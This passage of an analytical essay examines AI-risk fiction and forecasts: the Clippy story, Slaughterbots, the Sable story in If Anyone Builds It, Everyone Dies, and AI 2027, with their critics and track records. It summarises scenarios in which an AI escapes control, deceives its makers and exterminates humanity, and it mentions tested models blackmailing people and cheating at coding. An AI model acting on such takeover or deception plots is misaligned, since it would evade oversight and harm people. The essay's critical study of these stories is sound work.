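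It then reads an old web page about Clippy, an AI that behaves well until it can seize power. HQU notices that its situation matches and assigns a 0.001% probability to being Clippy. Clippy's plan ends with control over its rewards, and those rewards would be so enormous that even this tiny chance makes Clippy's actions attractive. Each time HQU leans towards one of those actions, it counts this as more evidence that it is Clippy, and the estimate soon reaches 0.1%.

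By morning Clippy has copied itself out of the company. Over the next week it gets money and computing power, spreads to about a billion devices, and starts quarrels online so that people can't organise a response. A national laboratory has a far bigger AI, LevAIthan, which recognises the danger and tells its overseers to push the red button. But LevAIthan's builders made it safe by having humans check its work at many points, which also made it slow. The managers who read the warning have no authority to push it, so they order a second run to confirm the result. Clippy destroys the laboratory's computer, trains a much more capable successor and wipes out humanity with microscopic machines.

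Branwen linked to research papers and news reports throughout *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*. He later offered the story twice on the same page, first with the links hidden and then with them showing. In the story's LessWrong comments, he explained that he wanted people to dismiss the technical language as invented on a first reading and discover on a second that the papers were real. He suspected he was overestimating how many would read it twice.

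nostalgebraist, who blogs about language models under that name, had read many of the papers and still couldn't work out what HQU was. How many layers of training are nested inside one another, which of them evolves, and what does the system remember from one task to the next? There was also a problem with the world around it. Evolution needs a huge number of trial runs. If companies can afford that many runs of something as clever as HQU, slightly simpler systems should already be very powerful, and nostalgebraist wondered why they hadn't taken over first. This is a more serious complaint than a wrong footnote. Each paper may be sound, but a possibility story needs every step to be credible in a world where the earlier steps have happened.

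Another reader called the links a Gish gallop, a debating trick in which a speaker makes more weak arguments than an opponent has time to answer. A third gave the example of a link that was supposed to support the idea that a network can learn to search through possible moves internally. It led to the paper on MuZero, a game-playing program whose designers had built in the search themselves. On this point nostalgebraist sided with Branwen, because MuZero's network learns to predict the results of that search and might learn to do some searching itself. The critic answered, correctly, that the paper didn't show that it had, though the story only requires that it be possible.

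A defender pointed out that a Gish gallop is a set of separate arguments for one conclusion, whereas Branwen had written a single chain with a reference for each step. The distinction is fair, but it also means that readers who want to rely on the chain have to check every step.

The same thread contains a long digression about the word "plausible". One participant had called the Gish gallop accusation plausible, meaning a chance of about 1%, which shocked another who took the word to mean at least 10% or so. Some others thought "plausible" was weaker than "possible", and some thought it was stronger. Writers of possibility stories often use the word, and their readers evidently disagree about how high a probability it implies.

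A cryptography researcher complained that Branwen went wrong whenever he reached a subject the researcher knew. Clippy makes its first money from an arithmetic flaw in a new digital currency, and the researcher said that no practical system of that type does arithmetic that way, because it would be hopelessly slow. The researcher ended by hoping that nobody would generalise from fictional evidence. Branwen replied that cryptocurrency projects make equally absurd mistakes all the time. Whoever is right, this step in the story is easy to replace, since Clippy could get money in other ways.

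Manufacturing is harder to replace. One reader asked how Clippy could build its microscopic machines without factories, and thought people might panic and shut everything down while it tried. Branwen answered that the story contains other weapons. Another reader accepted that Clippy could kill everyone but doubted it would last long afterwards, because it would have to keep mines, power stations and repair shops running with whatever robots already existed. This objection applies to any story in which an AI wants to outlive its victims. The outcome is still possible, but the objection suggests that such an AI would have reason to wait until machines could run an economy without people.

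Another critic went through the plot line by line, calling each step impossible. Most of the objections were that Clippy is the only clever actor in a world where no one else adapts. The critic argued that thousands of specialised models would already have found any flaws a general model could find in well-guarded software, and that advertisers would already be using any software that could talk people into anything. Companies that sell computing power on a large scale also want documents and face-to-face meetings. The critic doubted that an AI would understand its own reward system, since neither humans nor sperm whales understand theirs.

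People replied that general models often beat specialised ones, as GPT-2 had done on several language tasks in 2019. They also argued that software flaws survive because many of those who find them sell them to governments instead of reporting them, that an AI could hire people to go to its meetings, and that a digital mind can alter itself much more easily than a brain can. One defender conceded that it was somewhat implausible for a single engineer to train Clippy in a world without comparable specialised models. The critic answered that they had only meant to find flaws in this particular narrative. Given that limited aim, the two sides hardly disagreed, because a defender of the wider worry can give up this path and propose another.

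Developments since 2022 have supported the story's defenders on general models. Large AI companies' general-purpose systems are now very good at finding software flaws, and the companies restrict that ability in the versions they sell to the public. They also let models browse the live web and run programs, as MoogleBook does. Branwen's reporting rule was a good guess too. Its limit of 50,000 petaflop-days is about 4.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, and the European Union's AI Act later set one at 10²⁵.

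The critic was closer to the truth about the competition. Several companies have models of similar strength, and no overnight experiment has surpassed them all. HQU looks dated because the leading models learned first from human writing rather than evolving from random code.

HQU becomes dangerous by taking a story about AI as a clue to its own nature, and one reader asked whether Branwen could keep web crawlers away from the page. Researchers have since tested whether training on such text changes how models behave. In January 2025 an Anthropic team reported that extra training on invented documents about reward hacking could make a model more inclined to game its grading instead of doing the task, even though the documents only discussed the behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on varying amounts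 of text about AI. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models' choices worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of bad choices from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. The models were small by current standards and the researchers added a great many documents, so neither result implies that one short story matters much.

### *Slaughterbots*

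The short film *Slaughterbots* (2017) depicts mass killings by small autonomous drones, without any superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made it with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology. It opens with a product launch, where a smiling executive shows off a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and carries a small explosive charge. The drone attacks a dummy on stage. The film then cuts to news reports of unknown attackers using swarms of these drones to murder politicians and then students. Russell says at the end that the film shows the result of combining technologies that already exist. Campaigners screened it in Geneva in November 2017, during United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

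Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had worked on the Pentagon's policy for such weapons, replied in *IEEE Spectrum* that December. He accepted that somebody could build the drone, but objected to four assumptions in the plot: that governments would mass-produce them as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence would work, that governments couldn't keep the weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could organise attacks on this scale. He thought these assumptions ranged from questionable to fanciful, and noted that even chicken wire would stop a tiny drone.

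Russell replied in the same magazine with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark. They argued mainly that because an autonomous weapon doesn't need a person to guide it, a few people could launch as many as they could afford. This bears most directly on Scharre's fourth point, because a large attack would no longer need a large organisation. It also makes his third point more worrying, since a small leak from a military stockpile could arm a small group. They wanted a ban before manufacturers began mass production, so that it would matter less how well defences worked.

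The war in Ukraine has since tested parts of the scenario. Both sides make small explosive drones by the million, so Scharre's doubts about mass production look weaker, although armies use the drones against soldiers and vehicles, and human pilots still steer most of them. Some have software that keeps tracking a target after the pilot loses the signal. Scharre was right that defences would appear. Soldiers jam the radio links, shoot drones down with shotguns and hang nets over roads. But drones still cause a large share of the casualties, and makers have got round jamming by connecting the drone to its pilot with a fibre-optic cable. Militant groups have used modified commercial drones in smaller attacks, but no known attack resembles the massacre of the students.

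Diplomacy has moved more slowly. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, with three against. The UN Secretary-General called for a binding treaty by 2026. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement, and in 2026 the delegates were still arguing over a draft text.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

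No one can check a story about human extinction against events in the same way. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, devote one of the three parts of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) to such a story. A company called Galvanic sets its new AI, Sable, to work on a large collection of mathematical problems. Sable escapes, gathers resources and eventually causes a pandemic, and humanity doesn't survive.

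In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose this setup because it is "plausible and easy to write". They made Galvanic fairly careful so that Sable would face a challenge, but not careful enough, partly for realism. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they say they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible scenario among the plausible ones. They think Sable could quite plausibly have become superintelligent almost at once if Galvanic had told it to improve itself, but that such a fast story would have felt less plausible. They tried to keep events "sounding plausible, while also keeping them actually relatively plausible".

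This is a reasonable choice for a possibility story, since a slow rise gives people more chances to stop Sable and so makes the authors' task harder. They also picked the path partly to suit readers' expectations, so readers shouldn't treat its pace as their forecast. But they call the ending their actual best guess, given what is physically possible.

The video channel AI in Context retold the story in 40 minutes and published a list of its changes. Some simplified the story. Others made Sable more like existing systems. In the book, Sable reasons in raw numbers instead of words, which the most powerful models of the time didn't do. These changes were easy to make without breaking the plot. A believer can take this as a sign that many paths lead to the same outcome, but a storyteller who has already decided on the ending can adjust nearly any plot to reach it.

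Sable's story also covers only part of the argument. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. The story mainly addresses the second question and has to assume an answer to the first to begin.

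In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the book uses stories in place of evidence throughout. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and open by saying that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. By their count, the chapter arguing that AIs will end up with alien motives has about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented AI called Mink, but effectively no research on real models. The supplement does list real incidents, such as models that blackmailed people in tests or cheated at coding. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are very human behaviours, the opposite of what a theory of alien motives predicts.

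Barnett and colleagues are especially critical of an analogy about dragons. Yudkowsky and Soares use it to answer the suggestion that AI might improve slowly enough for people to correct its faults. They say that enslaved dragons would roast their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grew. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody knows how the speed of a dragon's growth affects its safety, because there are no dragons. Developers have made real language models more controllable by releasing them, finding problems and fixing them. This is a strong reply to the analogy, but a weaker one to the underlying argument that repairs made while an AI is too weak to resist might fail once it is strong enough to win.

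In *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic describes a further weakness of the parables. In one of them, a king threatens to execute any alchemist who fails to turn lead into gold, along with the alchemist's whole village, and many still try. The critic assumed that the gold stood for godlike AI, which nobody can make, and the king's threat for the bankruptcy awaiting companies that promise it. Yudkowsky and Soares meant the gold to stand for an AI with the right goals and the king for an AI that kills everyone. Both readings fit the plot, so the plot isn't evidence for either. The parable can still illustrate the intended argument to someone who knows it.

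When a user reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the same forum, one reader replied that many arguments about AI risk are "necessarily logical rather than empirical". The reader argued that the behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, when it could be too late to collect evidence, and that if a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, that is some reason to worry that a cleverer AI will think of it too. They also said that when researchers produce such behaviour in the laboratory, sceptics dismiss the experiment as artificial.

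The reader is right that nobody can demand observations of a superintelligence before anyone has built one. But this defends theory, whose premises people can dispute one at a time. Some of those premises are about existing systems. Barnett and colleagues argue, for instance, that training adjusts a network's connections directly, whereas evolution could shape human motives only through genes, so the book's comparison with evolution fails. Another reader replied that trainers don't choose those adjustments one by one either, because a simple rule makes them all. Unlike Sable's story, experiments on how trained behaviour carries over to new situations can help settle that dispute.

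## AI 2027 as both story and forecast

Yudkowsky and Soares didn't want readers to take the pace of Sable's rise as a forecast, but Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wanted readers to judge *AI 2027* by its dates. They published the story on April 3, 2025, described their goal as "predictive accuracy" and planned prizes for the best rival scenarios.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. He wrote the scenario with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, the highly ranked forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander volunteered to rewrite the others' material in an engaging style, and his co-authors joke that he wrote the fun parts and they wrote the boring ones. But Alexander (2025) says in *Introducing AI 2027* that he can't take credit for the forecast, or even for most of the writing.

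People took AI 2027 seriously partly because Kokotajlo had made a similar forecast before. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published an account of how AI would develop up to 2026. He foresaw $100 million training runs and American controls on chip exports. He wrongly expected a rise in AI propaganda, and he thought AI would not beat people at the board game Diplomacy until 2025, but it did so in 2022. His record is impressive, though many people make predictions and mostly those who did well are remembered.

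### The plot and its dates

In the story, AI agents are clumsy in mid-2025. By the end of that year a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has trained Agent-1, which is especially good at helping with AI research. OpenBrain uses each model to build the next. Agent-2 arrives in January 2027 and never stops learning. China steals a copy. By September, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and thinks roughly 50 times as fast. A Chinese rival is two months behind, and OpenBrain isn't sure Agent-4 is on its side.

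The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, and machines take over most of the economy and kill people once they no longer need them. By 2035 the only humanlike creatures left are tame ones that sit in mock offices and approve of everything. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds systems that people can monitor. Humans stay in control, although a small group of executives and officials holds most of the power.

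AI 2027 draws on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its authors wrote the story forwards, one period at a time, then scrapped it and started again. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. They wrote the race ending first, then added the other to depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

AI 2027 took its title from its authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely. Their medians were later than 2027. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the odds are even. The two differ when something could take far longer than expected but can't arrive much sooner. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2029, and there is a 75% chance that superhuman AI doesn't arrive in 2027.

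Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 before publication, and others on the team had later medians. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five futures would be slower. The team kept 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying. A footnote on the front page mentioned the longer medians, and in November 2025 the team added a plainer note to the main text. Two months later, the AI Futures Project was still correcting newspapers, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

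Writing forwards can also make the events in a story happen too soon. If each stage could overrun by years but could finish only a few months early, a writer who gives every stage its most likely length will probably make the total too short.

AI 2027 tells a concrete story because claims about the future are often too vague to check. Writing out the full scenario also revealed questions and connections that had gone unnoticed. It compares the exercise to the American military's war games about Taiwan, which are worth running even though no real war would follow the script.

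In October 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gave another reason for writing scenarios. It argues that many policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they help. Someone who wants to retrain displaced workers, for instance, has to say which jobs the AI won't also take. The paper also includes a question from Gwern Branwen, who wrote the Clippy story, for people who want to beat China to advanced AI: what would the winner do with a one-year lead? The project's writers caught a mistake of their own this way. They had wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause, then realised that neither country would have the technology to check that the other was complying, so they added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the plot.

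This use of fiction stands up well to Yudkowsky's objections, because a story can reveal a real gap in a plan even if its events never happen. A story is much less useful for showing that a plan is good, and *AI 2027* accepts that a policy can succeed in a plausible story and still be a bad policy.

They also acknowledge the drawbacks. A storyteller can't easily write that the government nationalises AI "with 38% probability", the problem Yudkowsky mocked with his titanium sword example. Writing out a future in great detail may also lead its author to overestimate how likely it is.

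### Marcus's eight lottery tickets

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry's promises, thinks readers have made the same mistake. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he praises the intentions behind AI 2027 but argues that it persuades through narrative technique rather than forecasting. The novelist Ewan Morrison helped him spot the tricks. When a reader might ask how anyone built Agent-3, the scene moves to the President, whose advisers have seen it in a briefing. The language starts out neutral and becomes more emotional.

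Marcus's technical complaint is that *AI 2027* barely explains how OpenBrain makes each agent more impressive than the last. Agent-2 improves by training on data that other copies generate. This works for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, but Marcus says nobody knows how to do it for questions such as how a tariff would affect the world economy. He likens Agent-3's "neuralese", wordless reasoning like Sable's, to the positronic brains of *Star Trek*. The comparison is a little unfair, since researchers had tried the idea before 2025, but their small experiments were a long way from the finished system that *AI 2027* describes for the spring of 2027.

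Marcus then calculates a probability by supposing that the story needs eight independent things to happen, each with a 5% chance, a figure he considers generous. The chance of all eight is 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion, which he says is much lower than his chance of being hit by an asteroid.

The answer depends heavily on the 5%, which Marcus made up. If each step has an 80% chance, the product is 0.8⁸, or about 17%.

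The steps aren't independent either. If eight events each have a 5% chance, the probability that all of them happen can be anywhere from zero to 5%, depending on how they are linked. If all eight depended on one thing, such as whether AI can do most AI research, the joint probability would be 5%, more than a billion times Marcus's figure. The real links are looser, but an AI that speeds up research makes the next AI more likely.

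Multiplying the steps' probabilities also treats a late step as a failed one. Marcus says that if one step is late, the whole timeline moves back, so the same events could still happen a few years later. As with Clippy, the general outcome can be more likely than any one exact path to it. Marcus seems to accept this, because he won't promise that human-level AI is more than ten years away.

His complaint about vividness still holds. Someone reading the story can't tell which steps the authors think are nearly certain and which are guesses, and the forecasters in Istanbul rated a scenario as more probable when it had more detail. The authors did publish probabilities for superhuman coding in a supplement, but few readers will have them in mind after reading about the end of humanity. Marcus also points out that only one of the supplement's three forecasts had even odds of superhuman coding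 by 2027, and that the plot depends on far more than good coding.

### titotal and the models

AI 2027 came with five research supplements, on timelines, the speed of takeoff, computing power, AI goals and security. The timelines supplement forecasts the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company can do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods uses measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times people on software tasks, then finds the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate. The supplement puts this "time horizon" at 15 minutes at 80% success in early 2025 and extends the trend. It favours the second method, which adds estimates of the gaps between doing well on tests and doing real work.

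titotal, the physicist who had examined Yudkowsky's falling apple, went through the code in June 2025. The authors had given roughly 40% of the weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an infinite number of doublings takes 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, wherever it starts. One reader changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

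titotal also discovered that a graph the authors had been sharing didn't come from the model. And with only 11 data points from METR, titotal could draw six curves, each with some argument behind it, that put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland and Kokotajlo admit to several errors. They paid titotal $500. Changes prompted mainly by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the simpler method's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's settings. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

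They kept the disputed curve, however, and now think they should have given it more weight. Their main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon by definition, so if such an AI is possible, the trend has to bend upwards at some point. That's a reasonable argument for an eventual bend, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or that 10% is the right figure.

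titotal's broader view is that nobody should base life decisions on a model that has neither a strong theory behind it nor a good fit to past data. Lifland replies that people can't avoid making some assumption. Anyone who goes to law school is betting that AI won't soon make the degree worthless, whether or not they put a number on it, and he thinks "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". He is probably right, provided people know how rough the modeling is. Nobody looking at the original graphs could have guessed that corrections would soon move the median by more than two years.

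Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, praised titotal's work but objected that its title, which called the models "bad", was an attempt to lower the project's prestige. A LessWrong commenter on that post called this objection an isolated demand for rigour, meaning a strict standard applied to only one side. *AI 2027* also aimed to change the prestige of an idea, and it used gripping storytelling and a publicity campaign, which work just as well for false claims as for true ones.

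A defender who had worked on the project answered that dozens if not hundreds of people had commented on drafts before the publicity began. But a co-author said in the same thread that almost none of them had looked at the timelines write-up, that it had received about 5% as much effort as the story, and that nobody had raised titotal's criticisms. The defence therefore holds for the story but not for the timelines write-up, which titotal had criticised.

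The thread is also relevant to whether the models or the story persuaded people. The defender called the timelines model a rough check that had little to do with why the team held its views. Another commenter said that most people they had talked to outside AI research were extremely surprised to hear that the models hadn't generated the story. Kokotajlo thought this understated the models' role. He said the team had written the models and the story in parallel, had taken the computing figures directly from one supplement and the AIs' goals largely from another, and would have rewritten the story if the timelines model had made 2027 look implausible.

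Nobody seems to have surveyed readers about what persuaded them. If even the reviewers skipped the timelines write-up, few other people are likely to have studied it. The story probably did most to persuade readers, while the graphs reassured them that somebody had done the calculations.

### The record so far

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the real world had moved at about 65% of the story's pace on things they could measure. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above their prediction of $18 billion. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, though they admitted that some had been easy. In July they raised the overall figure to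 about 75%.

The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions, and the result depends on the method. It averaged over categories and got 65%. A simple average of the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of those are about computing power. The measure most central to the plot, how much AI speeds up software research, was well behind. One critic noted that, by the project's own estimate, it stood at 17% of the prediction.

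During 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts to later dates, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates because time horizons were doubling faster than expected and coding agents had become much more useful.

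In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and introduced forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up engineers. They wrote that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", one of which was that predictions could differ vastly depending on how sharply people think the curve bends. titotal had made much the same complaint a year earlier.

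Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the story. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They call an AI researcher superhuman if a company would rather have only AI researchers of that kind than only the best human ones.

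This supported the story but counted against the formal model. Less than three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive version had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

Marcus had doubted that agents would be great at helping with AI research by the end of 2025, and he was mostly right. The AI 2027 team judged that AI helped a lot with coding that year but less with the rest of research, and METR had found in a controlled trial that early-2025 tools made open-source programmers slower. But Marcus was wrong to expect such agents to stay in a "just a demo" phase for years. Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, and METR's estimate implies that AI was speeding up research considerably by the autumn. That estimate covers only one company, and *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records many sceptical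 reactions to it. Still, even the low end of METR's range is hard to reconcile with a technology that is still just a demo.

Every prediction that can be checked so far comes from the part of the story before it splits into two endings. Both endings share that part, so a correct prediction about 2026 is no evidence about which ending is closer to the truth. The record supports the forecasters' view that AI will speed up the development of better AI, and makes it more likely that some company will face OpenBrain's choice. Whether an AI like Agent-4 would deceive its makers, or kill people once it no longer needed them, depends on its motives, which revenue figures and coding scores don't measure.

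### Its readers and the race

About a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks, according to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit. It runs the channel AI in Context, which made a video about *AI 2027* and also filmed Sable's story. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) reports that the *AI 2027* video had 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million hours of viewing by December 2025, an average of between nine and ten minutes a view. One critic complained that the video left out important caveats, especially how much the forecast depends on its authors' guesses. Another showed it to acquaintances, who dismissed it as more AI hype.

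The scenario also reached people in power. Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo for *The New York Times* that May in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Soon afterwards, Vice President JD Vance told Douthat that he had read *AI 2027* and was worried. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026.

Marcus thinks this attention does harm. The authors want to slow the race to build powerful AI, but he argues that a story in which such AI is imminent is practically marketing material for OpenAI and Anthropic, because it helps them raise money. He also argues that a plot about rivalry with China encourages the hawks in both countries, and complains that the authors never considered working with China. Vance's interview gives some support to the concern about rivalry. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if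 it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. But he could easily have held that view before he read the scenario.

The authors had said from the start that *AI 2027* was not a recommendation. They made their recommendation in July 2026 in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which includes an agreement between the United States and China to slow down. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe it as a proposal, not a prediction. In their November update, the authors also called for an industry-wide pause. These proposals answer the complaint about cooperation but not the one about marketing, since an investor could read the November update as a reason to buy shares in AI companies.
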